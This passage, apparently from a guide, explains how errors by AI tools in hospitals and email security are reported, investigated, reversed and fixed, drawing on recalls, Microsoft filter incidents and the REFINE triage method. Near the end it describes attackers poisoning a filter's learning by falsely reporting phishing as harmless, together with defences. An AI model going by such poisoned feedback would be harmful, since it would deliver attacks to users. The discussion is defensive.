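**Patient safety organizations** in the United States collect reports from many providers and look for patterns that one hospital could not see. ECRI, a nonprofit, and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices run one that has gathered more than 8 million reports. ECRI also has a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology, and has added a way to report suspected AI errors. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they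 warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

The FDA accepts reports about medical devices. Manufacturers must report certain events, while clinicians and patients may choose to. The tool in this example might not be a device at all, since much documentation software falls outside the FDA's authority. This gap is serious because AI scribes were the AI tools that respondents encountered most often (37%) in an ECRI survey of 124 people.

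A hospital should let a doctor report once, in the safety-reporting system, and have the safety team pass the report on, rather than expect one tired doctor to contact all five. Collecting reports doesn't make care safer by itself. HHS OIG's *The PSO Program*, a review of patient safety organizations by the US health department's inspector general, reports that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018.

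### Where a report about a message goes

An employee who receives a suspicious message, or finds a harmless one marked as dangerous, usually starts with a button as well. In early 2026, Microsoft extended such a button in its Teams chat software to customers on a cheaper security plan. Employees can report a message as a security risk or as "not a security risk", which covers false positives. The report then takes three steps:

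1. It arrives on a page of Microsoft's Defender security portal, in a mailbox that the organization has chosen, or in both.
2. An analyst in the SOC checks whether the employee is right. If so, the analyst makes the case correction, by releasing the harmless message or removing the dangerous one from everyone else's inbox.
3. The SOC or the software sends the example to the vendor, which can change the filter.

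The analyst's check matters because a good phishing message convinces people that it is safe. A system that released every message users reported as harmless would also release phishing messages that had fooled them.

The third step is easy to miss. The button is an opt-in feature, and administrators choose where reports go, so a security team should confirm that reports about a faulty filter reach the vendor. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one invoice at each of 500 companies. Each SOC sees one odd message and may reasonably release it without reporting it. Only the vendor can see that 500 companies had similar errors, and it needs the SOCs' reports to do so.

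Employees also can't report a message they don't know about. If the filter quarantines an invoice without telling the recipient, the first complaint may come from an unpaid supplier. A weekly list of quarantined messages could help the recipient notice the error sooner.

### What to write in a report

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) proposes a standard set of contents for reports on healthcare AI. The table shows the most important items, filled in for the invented discharge summary.

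| Item | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The vendor needs to reproduce the error, and the next version may behave differently. | Discharge-drafting tool, version 4.2 |
| Intended use | A tool can fail because someone used it for a job it was not built for. | Drafting summaries for a doctor to edit and sign. The hospital used it as intended. |
| Input | The cause may lie in the record and not in the model. | Cardiology note: "Known MS, moderate. AF." |
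| Output | The exact words show what kind of error it was. | "Past history: multiple sclerosis, atrial fibrillation." |
| Stated uncertainty | A confident error calls for a different remedy from one that came with a warning. | None. The draft did not mark the expansion as a guess. |
| What the user did | This shows whether review worked. | The doctor signed without noticing. The GP noticed two days later. |
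| Consequence | It determines how urgent the problem is. | No change in treatment. The patient read the summary and was frightened. |
| Corrective action | Others need to know what remains to be done. | The doctor amended the summary and called the patient and GP. The vendor has the example. |
| Number of uses | Without it, nobody can work out how common the error is. | 1,840 summaries with this version. In 46 the notes contained "MS", and the tool expanded 3 of them wrongly. |

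Recording only that "no harm occurred" would hide how dangerous this error could be. Patients with atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heartbeat, often need a blood thinner, and a narrowed mitral valve affects which one is suitable. A doctor who relied on the summary could have prescribed the wrong drug.

The last row gives two possible rates. Three errors in 1,840 summaries is 0.16%, which sounds minor. Three in 46 is 6.5%, which means the tool can't safely expand this abbreviation. The first figure helps estimate the total harm, and the second helps the vendor decide what to fix. A report should therefore define what counts as a use.

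The version number matters because these products change often. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. They also propose recording the clinical setting, the group of patients affected and whether the error has happened before. Knowing the patient group could reveal, for example, that a tool fails mainly on people with an unusual combination of illnesses.

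Clinicians should not have to fill in all of this between patients. Software can add the product, version, input and output, and the safety team can look up the number of uses. The clinician then only has to describe what was wrong, what they did about it and what happened to the patient. The Patient Safety Authority asks people reporting to its database to write "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description and to name the product, because analysts who search for AI errors may otherwise never find the report.

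### Why errors go unreported

Reporting rates are low even for ordinary medical devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combines surveys of health professionals. About 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of studies, and results varied widely, so the gap is approximate, but it suggests that most people who encounter such an event never report one. AI adds several obstacles to reporting.

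**People don't notice the error.** Ratwani describes simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using an AI draft that contained a mistake, and 75% of the physicians missed it. Even if everyone who noticed had filed a report, three-quarters of these errors would have gone unreported.

**Staff may not know that AI was involved.** A nurse may see only a strange number on a screen. In ECRI's survey, 31% of respondents had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Most respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, so frontline staff may be even less certain. Nicoleta Economou, who leads AI evaluation at Duke Health, says many hospitals have no consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system. Duke manages more than 100 algorithms.

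Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm. But most clinical AI works out of their sight, so a patient who complains about a wrong diagnosis in a letter has no reason to mention software.

**Near misses often go unreported.** A doctor who corrects an AI draft before signing it has prevented harm and has little reason to report the error as well. It may not even be clear that there is anything to report. In the Betsy Lehman Center interview *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones, the Patient Safety Authority's data director, asks whether a clinician who rightly ignores an AI recommendation has witnessed a safety event. She suspects that many clinicians see this as a normal part of working with AI.

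An error that a reviewer catches is still worth reporting because the next reviewer may miss it. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report events even when they cause no serious injury, and such events make up 96% of its reports. Researchers needed these reports as well as those of serious injuries to find that falls on the day of discharge were more than two and a half times as likely to cause serious injury as falls at other times.

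**Staff fear blame.** Someone who reports that the AI was wrong may also be admitting that they signed off on its output. ECRI's list of the main threats to patient safety in 2026 includes a culture of blame and the failure to recognize and report harm (reproduced in Heath, 2026). Joyce and colleagues want lawmakers to consider legal protection for organizations that share information about AI errors.

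Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, surveyed 109 people in one Romanian healthcare network. Those who had witnessed an AI error or near miss were more inclined to change their practice to protect themselves legally than those who had not (3.6 versus 3.2 on a five-point scale). The survey did not count reports, so it can't show whether this inclination stopped people from reporting errors.

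**They don't know where to report.** Popa and colleagues also asked staff to rate their access to reporting routes, templates and oversight. Nurses, who spend the most time with patients, gave the lowest ratings, averaging 2.6 out of 5. Legal and compliance staff gave some of the highest, averaging 3.6, although the groups were small.

**People who report errors may get no reply.** The people who handle reports are often unit managers with many other duties, according to *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*. Some said they compiled statistics by hand because their software was slow or poorly designed. These managers may have little time to write back.

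A hospital that receives no reports about an AI tool knows very little about how safe the tool is. The number of reports may rise sharply after staff training, which would probably be good news. Pennsylvania's total passed 300,000 reports in 2024, and Jones thinks such increases more often come from people recognizing and reporting more events than from more events happening.

### What public databases can show

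MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, is useful for learning how devices fail, because a single detailed report can reveal a failure that nobody had considered. But it cannot show how often a device fails. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, which covers a blood-pressure treatment, explains that MAUDE does not include the number of devices used or procedures performed.

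Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an analysis of 266 FDA reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. These percentages don't measure how often AI errors harm patients, because people are more likely to file a report when someone is hurt, and the 266 reports probably leave out errors that clinicians fixed without telling anyone. The reports also seldom separate the AI's part in an event from faulty hardware, lost data or a user's mistake.

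In general, if a tool has $U$ uses, an error rate of $e$, and staff report a share $g$ of the errors, the number of reports is

$$R = U \times e \times g$$

MAUDE gives $R$. Dividing $R$ by the number of uses gives $e \times g$, not the error rate. The invented figures below show how much this difference matters.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Uses | 400,000 | 20,000 |
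| Reports per 10,000 uses | 1 | 5 |
| Share of errors that staff report | 2% | 25% |
| Actual errors per 10,000 uses | 50 | 20 |

Tool A makes errors two and a half times as often as Tool B, but its users rarely report them. Tool A looks worse by total reports, with four times as many, but Tool B looks five times worse by reports per use. Buyers who chose by either measure could easily pick the wrong tool.

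Something similar happened with implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* compares a type that sits under the skin with one that has a wire through a vein. Reports of unnecessary shocks equalled 3.5% of devices distributed for the first type and 0.2% for the second, although trials and large registries found similar rates for the two types. One likely reason is that doctors are more likely to report a problem when they are unsure how to manage it. If the same applies to AI, new, unfamiliar tools will attract more reports than older ones that are just as faulty.

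Few adverse event reports about medical devices come from the people who use them. In the United States, healthcare facilities file about 0.5% of reports and voluntary reporters 0.7%, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, and manufacturers file most of the rest. Medical institutions in Israel file a larger share, 3.3% to 8.6%. A manufacturer can describe its product's software in detail but usually didn't see what happened at the bedside.

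Reports of AI errors are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulatory databases around the world. Most did not mark which devices use AI, search functions were poor, and approvals, incidents and recalls were usually stored separately. Researchers therefore have to look up products one at a time. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, researchers searched MAUDE by manufacturer and device name. They could then sort the results by type of problem, but the software category covers ordinary programs as well as AI.

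Europe has even fewer searchable incident records. The EU plans to collect reports of device incidents in a shared database called EUDAMED, but the incident section was not yet available when Ong and colleagues checked in May 2025. Each country kept its own records. A hospital in Spain that wanted to know whether an AI tool for reading scans had failed elsewhere in the EU would have had to consult many national sources, some closed to the public.

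### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act adds a reporting duty of its own. Under Article 73, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the deadlines. They run from when the provider or, where applicable, the organization using the system becomes aware of the incident:

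- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These are upper limits, and the provider must report sooner once it has established a likely link between the AI and the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. It must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wants to replace a faulty model at once should therefore notify them first.

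The reporting duty in the EU AI Act's *Article 73* formally starts on 2 August 2026, the date given on a website that reproduces the law. In practice, it covers no systems until the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for medical devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the European Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73, which was due a year earlier.

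Even in 2028, the AI Act's reporting duty will cover little of what goes wrong with medical AI, because for medical devices it is limited to incidents that breach EU laws protecting fundamental rights. If an AI tool that reads scans misses a tumor and the patient is harmed, the report goes through device vigilance, the existing system for medical device incidents. If the tool misses tumors far more often in one ethnic group, the provider may also have to report under the AI Act, because discrimination can breach fundamental rights. This division could change again. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

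Security teams will rarely report under Article 73, because most of their tools fall outside the high-risk category. The vendor remains the most important outside recipient of their error reports.

### Answering the person who reported

Someone who reports an error should learn at once who is dealing with it, and later what that person found and decided. If the decision is to change nothing, the answer should give the reason. In the invented case, the safety team might write:

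"You were right about the discharge summary. The tool expanded 'MS' wrongly in three summaries, including yours. We have corrected all three and told the patients and their GPs. The vendor is working on a fix. Until it arrives, please check every expanded abbreviation against the notes."

This gives the doctor something to do in the meantime. The team should send the last two sentences to everyone who uses the tool. An employee who reports a blocked invoice needs to know only whether the message was safe, whether it has been released and whether other messages were affected.

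There is little direct evidence that people report more AI errors when they get answers, though it seems obvious that they would. ECRI promises an answer to everyone who uses its network, but its announcement gives no figures on whether they report again. The closest evidence comes from Pennsylvania, where advisers work with each facility on how to report. Jones sees the rise in reports there as one sign that this work helps, but other things changed too, and the advisers do much more than send answers.

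A hospital could test the idea cheaply by promising an answer within a week on half of its wards, chosen at random, and comparing the number of useful reports with that from the other wards over the following six months. Answers are worth giving even if the number doesn't change, because a reporter who knows about a fault can watch for it.

### Telling the patient

Some countries already have general standards for telling patients about harm. *Adverse event reporting in healthcare* describes Australia's national framework, which calls for structured conversations with patients and families, a record of what staff told them, and support for the staff involved. Canadian guidelines ask professionals to explain what happened, discuss how the investigation will proceed, and offer emotional and practical help. Canadian hospitals can reimburse some of a patient's expenses without admitting legal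 liability.

An AI error needs the same openness and one additional fact, which is that software produced the mistake. The man with the narrowed heart valve might hear:

"The summary we sent to your GP said that you have multiple sclerosis. You do not. Software wrote the draft and misread an abbreviation, and the doctor who signed it did not notice. We have corrected your record and sent your GP the right version. Your treatment has not changed. We are checking whether the same thing happened to other patients, and you can call me if you have questions."

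The explanation covers both the software and the doctor, because blaming only one would be misleading. The woman with the wrong MRI result needed this kind of explanation. If the wrong summary had gone to an insurer or another hospital, the patient would also need to know that.

Staff may need practice reporting AI errors. In the Romanian survey, nurses averaged 2.8 out of 5 for confidence in explaining, documenting and reporting them to patients and the institution. Those who knew more about the relevant law were more confident, but this doesn't establish that teaching the law would help. Rehearsing a conversation like the one above seems at least as promising.

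A hospital should tell patients when it uses AI to write their documents. A line at the end of the discharge summary could read, "Software helped to write this summary. If anything looks wrong, please call this number." That would let patients report errors that the doctor missed. The hospital doesn't need to call a patient about every mistake that the doctor removed from a draft before signing it.

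## Stopping, reversing and fixing errors

A report describes one error as one person saw it. The team that receives it has seven jobs to do:

1. Confirm the error by giving the same version of the tool the same input.
2. Judge how far it has spread by searching for other cases that could have the same fault.
3. Stop it by switching off the tool or the faulty part, or by returning to an earlier version.
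4. Reverse its effects on patients, messages or accounts.
5. Find the cause.
6. Change the system so that the error does not recur.
7. Check that the change works and has not broken anything else.

The order of the first steps is flexible. If a tool may be recommending wrong drug doses, a hospital should stop it at once and count the affected patients afterwards. The team should also save the faulty version, its settings and its inputs before changing anything, or it may never find the cause.

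An LLM's errors are harder to confirm because it may answer differently each time, so one rerun without the error is not a reason to close the report. If a tool misreads an abbreviation in 6.5% of its attempts at the same note, a team has about a 49% chance of seeing the error at least once in ten attempts, and would need 45 attempts for a 95% chance.

To find other cases, a team should search for the input that triggers the fault. In the invented case from the previous section, a tool expanded "MS" to "multiple sclerosis" for a man with a narrowed heart valve. Searching the summaries for "multiple sclerosis" would miss any in which the tool had expanded "MS" to something else, such as "morphine sulfate". Searching the original notes for "MS" would find all 46 candidates. Checking those at five minutes each would take under four hours, compared with 153 hours for all 1,840 summaries.

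### Two faults in Microsoft's email filter

Two incidents in Exchange Online show how long this work can take, even for a company that controls the whole system.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | At 09:24 UTC, a machine-learning model began marking legitimate Gmail messages as spam. |
| 30 April | Administrators were comparing notes about the problem on a Microsoft forum. |
| 1 May | At 16:31 UTC, Microsoft reported that it had restored the previous model and that monitoring had confirmed the repair. |
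| 5 February 2026 | At 00:26 UTC, an updated rule for spotting dangerous links began quarantining legitimate messages. |
| 10 February | Microsoft disclosed that a fault in its unblocking process was holding up the release of messages. |
| 12 February | At 14:00 UTC, the incident ended, with the last messages released. |

In the Gmail incident, customers had trouble confirming that the fault was Microsoft's. In *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, an administrator posting as janakkhadka (2025) described messages that reached one recipient but were quarantined for another. The incident did not at first appear on that organization's service-health page, where Microsoft lists known problems. Without a notice there, each customer has to work out separately whether its own settings caused the problem.

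Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* reports that customers may have been able to protect themselves before the fix by creating rules to allow Gmail messages. That option mostly failed in February 2026. The filter had labelled the messages "High Confidence Phishing", which overrides most of a customer's own settings, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*. Administrators could release messages by hand, but this was slow. Some organizations routed their email through other systems or phoned partners to check what had arrived.

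The February fault came from a rule, which Microsoft did not describe as a learned model. According to *EX1227432* (2026), Microsoft's closing notice, the company had updated the rule to catch more sophisticated phishing. The news article *Microsoft* (2026) gives more detail from the company's preliminary report. A logic error marked thousands of legitimate links as phishing, so people couldn't open them in email or Teams. Administrators also received false warnings that someone had clicked a malicious link. Bugs in the systems that handle Microsoft's security signatures delayed the rollback.

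A security team should test its rollback before needing it, because a saved earlier version is of little use if the software that restores it is also broken.

### Restoring the filter does not restore the mail

A rollback affects only new messages, so someone also has to find messages already in a junk folder or quarantine and process them again.

In 2021, after a change it had made sent legitimate mail to junk folders, Microsoft stopped the fault before dealing with the misfiled messages. CyberTalk (2021) quotes its updates, which first announced that it had reverted the change and that email was arriving normally, and then that it was reprocessing the misfiled messages. If messages are released before the fault is stopped, the filter may catch them again.

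The effects of an error can remain after the error itself has been stopped. In an incident notice about its email filter, HENNGE told customers that its supplier had stopped the filter from wrongly detecting Microsoft links. HENNGE was still asking the supplier whether the quarantined messages could be released in bulk, and it advised customers in a hurry to release them one by one. Similarly, the statements Digitpatrox quotes about the Gmail fault are about the model, not the messages it had already misfiled.

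Releasing quarantined messages in bulk is risky because even a faulty filter catches some real attacks. If 200 of 10,000 quarantined messages are phishing, releasing everything would deliver all 200. If the team first rescans the messages with a repaired filter that catches 95% of phishing, only about ten would get through.

Some effects of an error cannot be reversed. In April 2025, Microsoft's Defender software wrongly flagged links to people's Adobe documents as malicious. Many of those links ended up at ANY.RUN, a service that analyzes suspicious files. TechRadar quotes ANY.RUN as saying that users uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files containing sensitive data from hundreds of companies. Microsoft later corrected the spam verdicts by reprocessing the affected links, but this did not undo the leak. ANY.RUN made the analyses private, which could not retrieve anything that outsiders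 had already copied.

A team can make reversal easier by logging every action the AI takes, with the time, the AI's version and the state of the affected system beforehand. Without that log, an administrator can unlock every locked account but can't tell which ones the AI locked by mistake and which a colleague locked for good reason.

### When to suspend a clinical tool

A hospital should decide before it starts using a tool what would make it stop, who can switch the tool off at night, and how staff will work without it. Suspending the whole tool is sensible when all of the following are true:

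- The error could seriously harm a patient before anyone puts it right.
- Reviewers have missed it or probably would.
- The team can't yet tell which cases are affected.
- Staff have a safe way of working without the tool.

If the team knows which cases are affected, it can switch off only part of the tool. The hospital with the "MS" problem could stop the tool from expanding abbreviations and keep the rest of the draft.

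The consequences of suspending an AI tool depend on what it does. If a drafting tool saves doctors five minutes on each of 20 summaries a day, they lose five hours during a three-day pause. A hospital can accept that loss even if the evidence of a problem is fairly weak. Pausing an AI that helps to read mammograms is much more serious. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard double reading did. At that rate, returning to double reading for 5,000 women would mean finding about seven fewer cancers at screening.

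A screening service may also be unable to return to its old way of working. AI reduced the number of readings in the MASAI trial by 44.2%, so returning to double reading would increase the radiologists' workload by about 79%. A service that has cut its staff to match the lower workload can't simply turn the AI off. It needs an agreement with another hospital, or permission to postpone appointments, before anything goes wrong.

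### Finding and rechecking patients

Emano Flow is a smartphone app that uses sound to estimate how fast and how much a person urinates. Doctors use such measurements to look for a blockage. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Emano Flow* (2026) records what happened after the app began recording sound in a different format.

The app's model was trained on audio with 44,100 samples a second. From 22 March to 29 May 2026, the app recorded 48,000 samples a second. Software that assumes the lower rate treats a 20-second recording as nearly 22 seconds of lower-pitched sound. The estimates of flow and volume were usually too high, which could make a weak flow look healthier than it was.

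The company, Emano Metrics, released corrected software on 29 May. Its first letter to customers in the FDA's record went out on 10 June, and an updated notice followed on 23 June. The company recalculated the results and gave clinics three instructions:

1. Review the corrected results, starting with patients for whom the data had informed a clinical decision.
2. Replace any downloaded reports from the affected period with the corrected versions, using a spreadsheet of links.
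3. Reply to confirm receipt of the notice.

These instructions are good because they prioritise the patients most likely to have had the wrong treatment and deal with copies outside the company's control. The 12-day delay between the new software and the letter is harder to defend. New measurements were right from 29 May, but doctors could still have used old ones to plan treatment during the delay. The FDA's general advice on recalls tells firms to notify the agency before they have all the information. Clinics would also benefit from an early warning, even if it only told them not to rely on results since 22 March.

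The fault was in versions 2.2.0 to 2.3.4 of the software surrounding the model. The model itself stayed at version 2.0.0, so rolling it back or retraining it would have been the wrong repair. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1292-2022* (2022) describes a similar failure in another urine-flow app, ProudP. When people used an iPhone feature that sends sound to hearing aids or AirPods, the phone could alter the recording, which made the app's readings too low. Developers of such tools need to check the input as carefully as the model.

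Emano Metrics could presumably correct old results because it still had the recordings. A hospital that deletes a tool's inputs after a week would have to ask patients to repeat their tests. Keeping inputs conflicts with privacy, since some are recordings of consultations. One compromise is to keep them for a fixed period longer than the hospital usually takes to discover a fault.

A look-back should include patients whose results seemed normal. MedTech Dive describes a fault in which Philips heart-monitoring software received ECG events that met the criteria for alerting the doctor, including episodes of atrial fibrillation, but did not pass them on. MedTech Dive does not describe the software as AI, but an AI tool can fail in the same way. Nobody complains about an alert that never arrived, so the hospital has to search the original data for events that should have produced one.

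### What recall records show

In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a product or removing it. Emano Flow's users kept the app and received new software. Some recalls affect only part of a product's stock. RegDataLab's *Z-0583-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) concerns DermaSensor, a device that helps doctors assess suspicious skin lesions. The recall affected only nine of the 343 units, but those could give incorrect results or delay a patient's referral.

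Removal is the stronger measure. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1242-2026* (2026) reports that Siemens is removing three brain-scan applications from certain CT systems because they lack FDA clearance. The record doesn't describe the applications as AI or mention wrong results, so it illustrates withdrawal, not an AI failure.

Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%) of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarizes another analysis, which found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. That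 analysis, a research letter titled *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* (2025), counts each pairing of a recall number and a device, so one fault can appear several times in the 182.

New devices deserve close attention, but more than half of these recalls came after the first year, so it would be too early for a hospital to relax its checks then. A device with no recall may also have faults that nobody has reported, for the reasons in the previous section.

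### Choosing a fix

Once the team knows the cause, it can choose among several kinds of change.

| Fix | What it changes | When it is suitable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local exception | The treatment of one sender, site or patient group | As a quick workaround for a narrow fault | It outlasts the fault and lets real errors or attacks through |
| Changed threshold | How much evidence the tool needs before it flags a case | The scores rank cases well, but the tool flags too many or too few | Fewer false positives usually mean more false negatives |
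| New prompt | The instructions that an LLM follows | The LLM lacks a rule or a local fact | Answers to unrelated cases change too |
| Retraining | The model itself | The errors form a pattern, and the team has reliable new examples | It takes time and can introduce new errors |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone uses the tool | No available fix makes the tool better than working without it | Staff lose the benefits and need another way to work |

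Exceptions are tempting because an administrator can add one in minutes. A new Microsoft email detector automatically quarantines messages containing hidden instructions for AI systems. In a July 2026 notice, Microsoft advises customers to report the detector's false positives and, if needed, to manage exceptions in a list of allowed and blocked items. Reporting a false positive matters more in the long run, because an exception helps only the customer who adds it.

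Old exceptions can become a serious weakness. In September 2026, customers' exceptions applied to 63% of emails impersonating business services, letting them through even though they had failed checks of who sent them, according to Microsoft's quarterly review of attacks, *Email threat landscape* (Touil, 2026). The figure doesn't show how many of the exceptions began as workarounds for a faulty filter, but an exception works the same way whatever the reason for it. Each one should have an owner and an expiry date, and cover as little as possible. Allowing one supplier's authenticated invoices is much safer than allowing everything that appears to come from the supplier's domain.

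When a team sets a threshold, it chooses which errors to have more of. Suppose a stricter standard for blocking email reduces wrongly blocked messages from 50 to 10 a day but raises missed phishing messages from 5 to 15. The change spares 40 legitimate messages and lets through 10 more attacks, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less than four times as much harm as a wrongly blocked message, and for most companies it does far more.

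### REFINE: learning from analysts' verdicts

SOC analysts produce a steady supply of corrections, because they decide every day which alerts to close and which to escalate. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a way to turn those decisions into better instructions for an LLM agent that triages alerts. The system rewrites a document of at most a few thousand words, which contains the agent's principles, triage steps, lessons and special cases, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

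It works as follows:

1. The system collects 100 recent alerts of one type, along with the analysts' verdicts. An LLM reads them all and writes the first set of rules.
2. The agent applies the rules, and the system compares its decisions with the verdicts. It picks small batches of five alerts to learn from, giving priority to missed threats, then to false alarms.
3. An LLM reads the agent's reasoning on the batch, works out what went wrong and rewrites the rules. It gets up to three rounds per batch. The system drops a revision that lowers sensitivity on the batch or improves nothing.
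4. Rules that catch every threat in the batch go on to a test on all 100 alerts.
5. At the end, the system rejects every version that missed even one of the known threats. It picks the most accurate of those that remain. If none remains, analysts continue to handle all the alerts.
6. After deployment, analysts check a sample of the alerts that the agent closed. One missed threat triggers a complete rewrite from the latest alerts. So does a clear fall in accuracy, for example by more than two standard deviations from its recent level.

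One run on 100 alerts about programs trying to steal Windows login credentials shows why step 5 matters. Eight of the alerts were threats. The first rules caught all eight but also escalated 44 of the 92 harmless alerts. A revision that trusted more programs raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but missed two threats. The most accurate version reached 94% but missed one threat, so the system rejected it and chose a version with 91% accuracy that missed none.

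The same run showed why step 4 is useful. Two revisions got all five alerts in their batches right but were only 21% and 22% accurate across all 100 alerts. A developer who fixes a prompt and tests it only on the reported errors could release one that is just as inaccurate.

The researchers tested the final rules on later alerts from a large company's SOC, using 150 alerts of each of four types. The figures are averages over three runs, and the last column is calculated from the published accuracy.

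| Type of alert | Threats in the test | Threats caught | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs running on a computer | 60 | 80.7% | 76% |
| Theft of Windows credentials | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

REFINE missed no threats in three of the four tests, but in the other it missed about 12 of 60 (a sensitivity of 0.807). It had caught every known threat of that type in the earlier alerts, so passing a test on past cases did not guarantee safety even soon afterwards. The test in step 5 is also easier than it could be, because it checks the rules on the same 100 alerts that the LLM used to write them. Keeping some known threats aside for the final test would make it stricter.

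The perfect scores need some caution too, especially the one based on only five threats. Rules that missed 45% of such threats would still catch all five about one time in 20. The perfect score on 66 phishing threats is much stronger evidence, because by the same reasoning it makes a miss rate above about 4% unlikely.

Without any learned rules, the same LLM caught 77.3% of the threats among the suspicious programs, so REFINE gained only about three percentage points there. Two other methods of learning from the verdicts caught 49% and 58%. Both optimized for accuracy and did not require the agent to catch every known threat. Their agents missed roughly twice as many threats as the agent that had learned nothing, which is a good reason to set a strict rule about missed threats and to compare every new version with the one it replaces.

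The results for stolen credentials show how quickly rules go out of date. Accuracy fell from 90.7% on the earlier alerts to 53.7% on the later ones. Most of the later harmless alerts (87.7%) came from programs that had not appeared before, such as new security software. The rules correctly closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones. The agent erred in the safer direction, by sending too many alerts to analysts. The rewriting in step 6 is meant to deal with such changes, but the researchers did not test it.

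REFINE's rules are also short enough for an analyst to read before they take effect. One competing method accumulated up to 58,000 tokens (pieces of words) of lessons for a single alert type, which is more than 12 times the length of REFINE's rules for that type and too long for anyone to check properly on a busy shift.

### How feedback misleads

A system that learns from its reviewers can also learn their mistakes. REFINE "missed no threats" in the sense that it missed none of the alerts analysts had escalated. If an analyst closed an alert about a real attack, that alert is recorded as harmless, and the next set of rules may close similar alerts.

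Reviewers often disagree. In the pilot for the ClinTraj audit described earlier, ten raters agreed little more than chance would predict on whether an AI's decision was unacceptable. Chen, Long and Wang treat disagreement between analysts as a difference in standards, which is partly fair, since one analyst may know that a server is important. But a system that must catch every known threat will follow the most cautious analyst. If nine analysts close a certain kind of alert and one escalates it, the rules have to escalate all alerts of that kind unless the cases differ in some detectable way.

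To guard against reviewers' mistakes, a team can have several people judge the same cases separately, discuss their disagreements and write down the standard they agree on. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because reviewers who trained together tend to make the same mistakes. Getting three verdicts on every alert would take too much work, so a team should save them for cases that will change the system.

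The AI's suggestions can also influence the human verdicts it later learns from. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors and reviewers who have seen its answers correct 42 of them, the rate in the Kenyan review. The records will show the other 58 as confirmed by a person. A team that measures errors by counting corrections will find 42 instead of 100, and retraining on these records will teach the model that its 58 uncorrected errors were right. The problem is even worse for alerts that an agent closes alone. If the software records "closed" as though it were an analyst's verdict, the agent learns only from its own decisions on those alerts.

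To prevent this, the software should record whether a person looked at each case, and whether they saw the AI's answer first. The team can then learn from verdicts that reviewers gave without seeing the AI's answer, or from later evidence such as a biopsy or a completed investigation. Reviewers need to judge only a sample of cases blind, as long as the sample includes cases in which everyone seemed to agree with the AI.

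Attackers may supply false feedback. Someone who has taken over several employees' accounts could report phishing messages as harmless so that the filter learns to deliver them. An attacker could also report a company's genuine invoices as phishing. REFINE doesn't protect against this, because its design assumes that nobody tampers with the alerts or verdicts. Its rule about known threats doesn't help either, because an attack falsely labelled as harmless is no longer among the threats that the rules must catch.

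The first safeguard is the analyst's check on users' reports, described in the previous section. A security team can also limit the influence of any one account or organization and investigate sudden bursts of similar reports. It should test every new version on a separate collection of confirmed attacks that everyday verdicts can't alter. An attacker would then have to deceive the analyst and also find an attack unlike any in the collection.

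### Controlling changes

Before releasing a fix, a team should run the old and new versions on the same cases. These should include the reported errors, similar cases that the tool already handled correctly, and known cases of the most dangerous diseases or attacks. A named person who did not write the fix should then approve it, with a written condition for returning to the old version.

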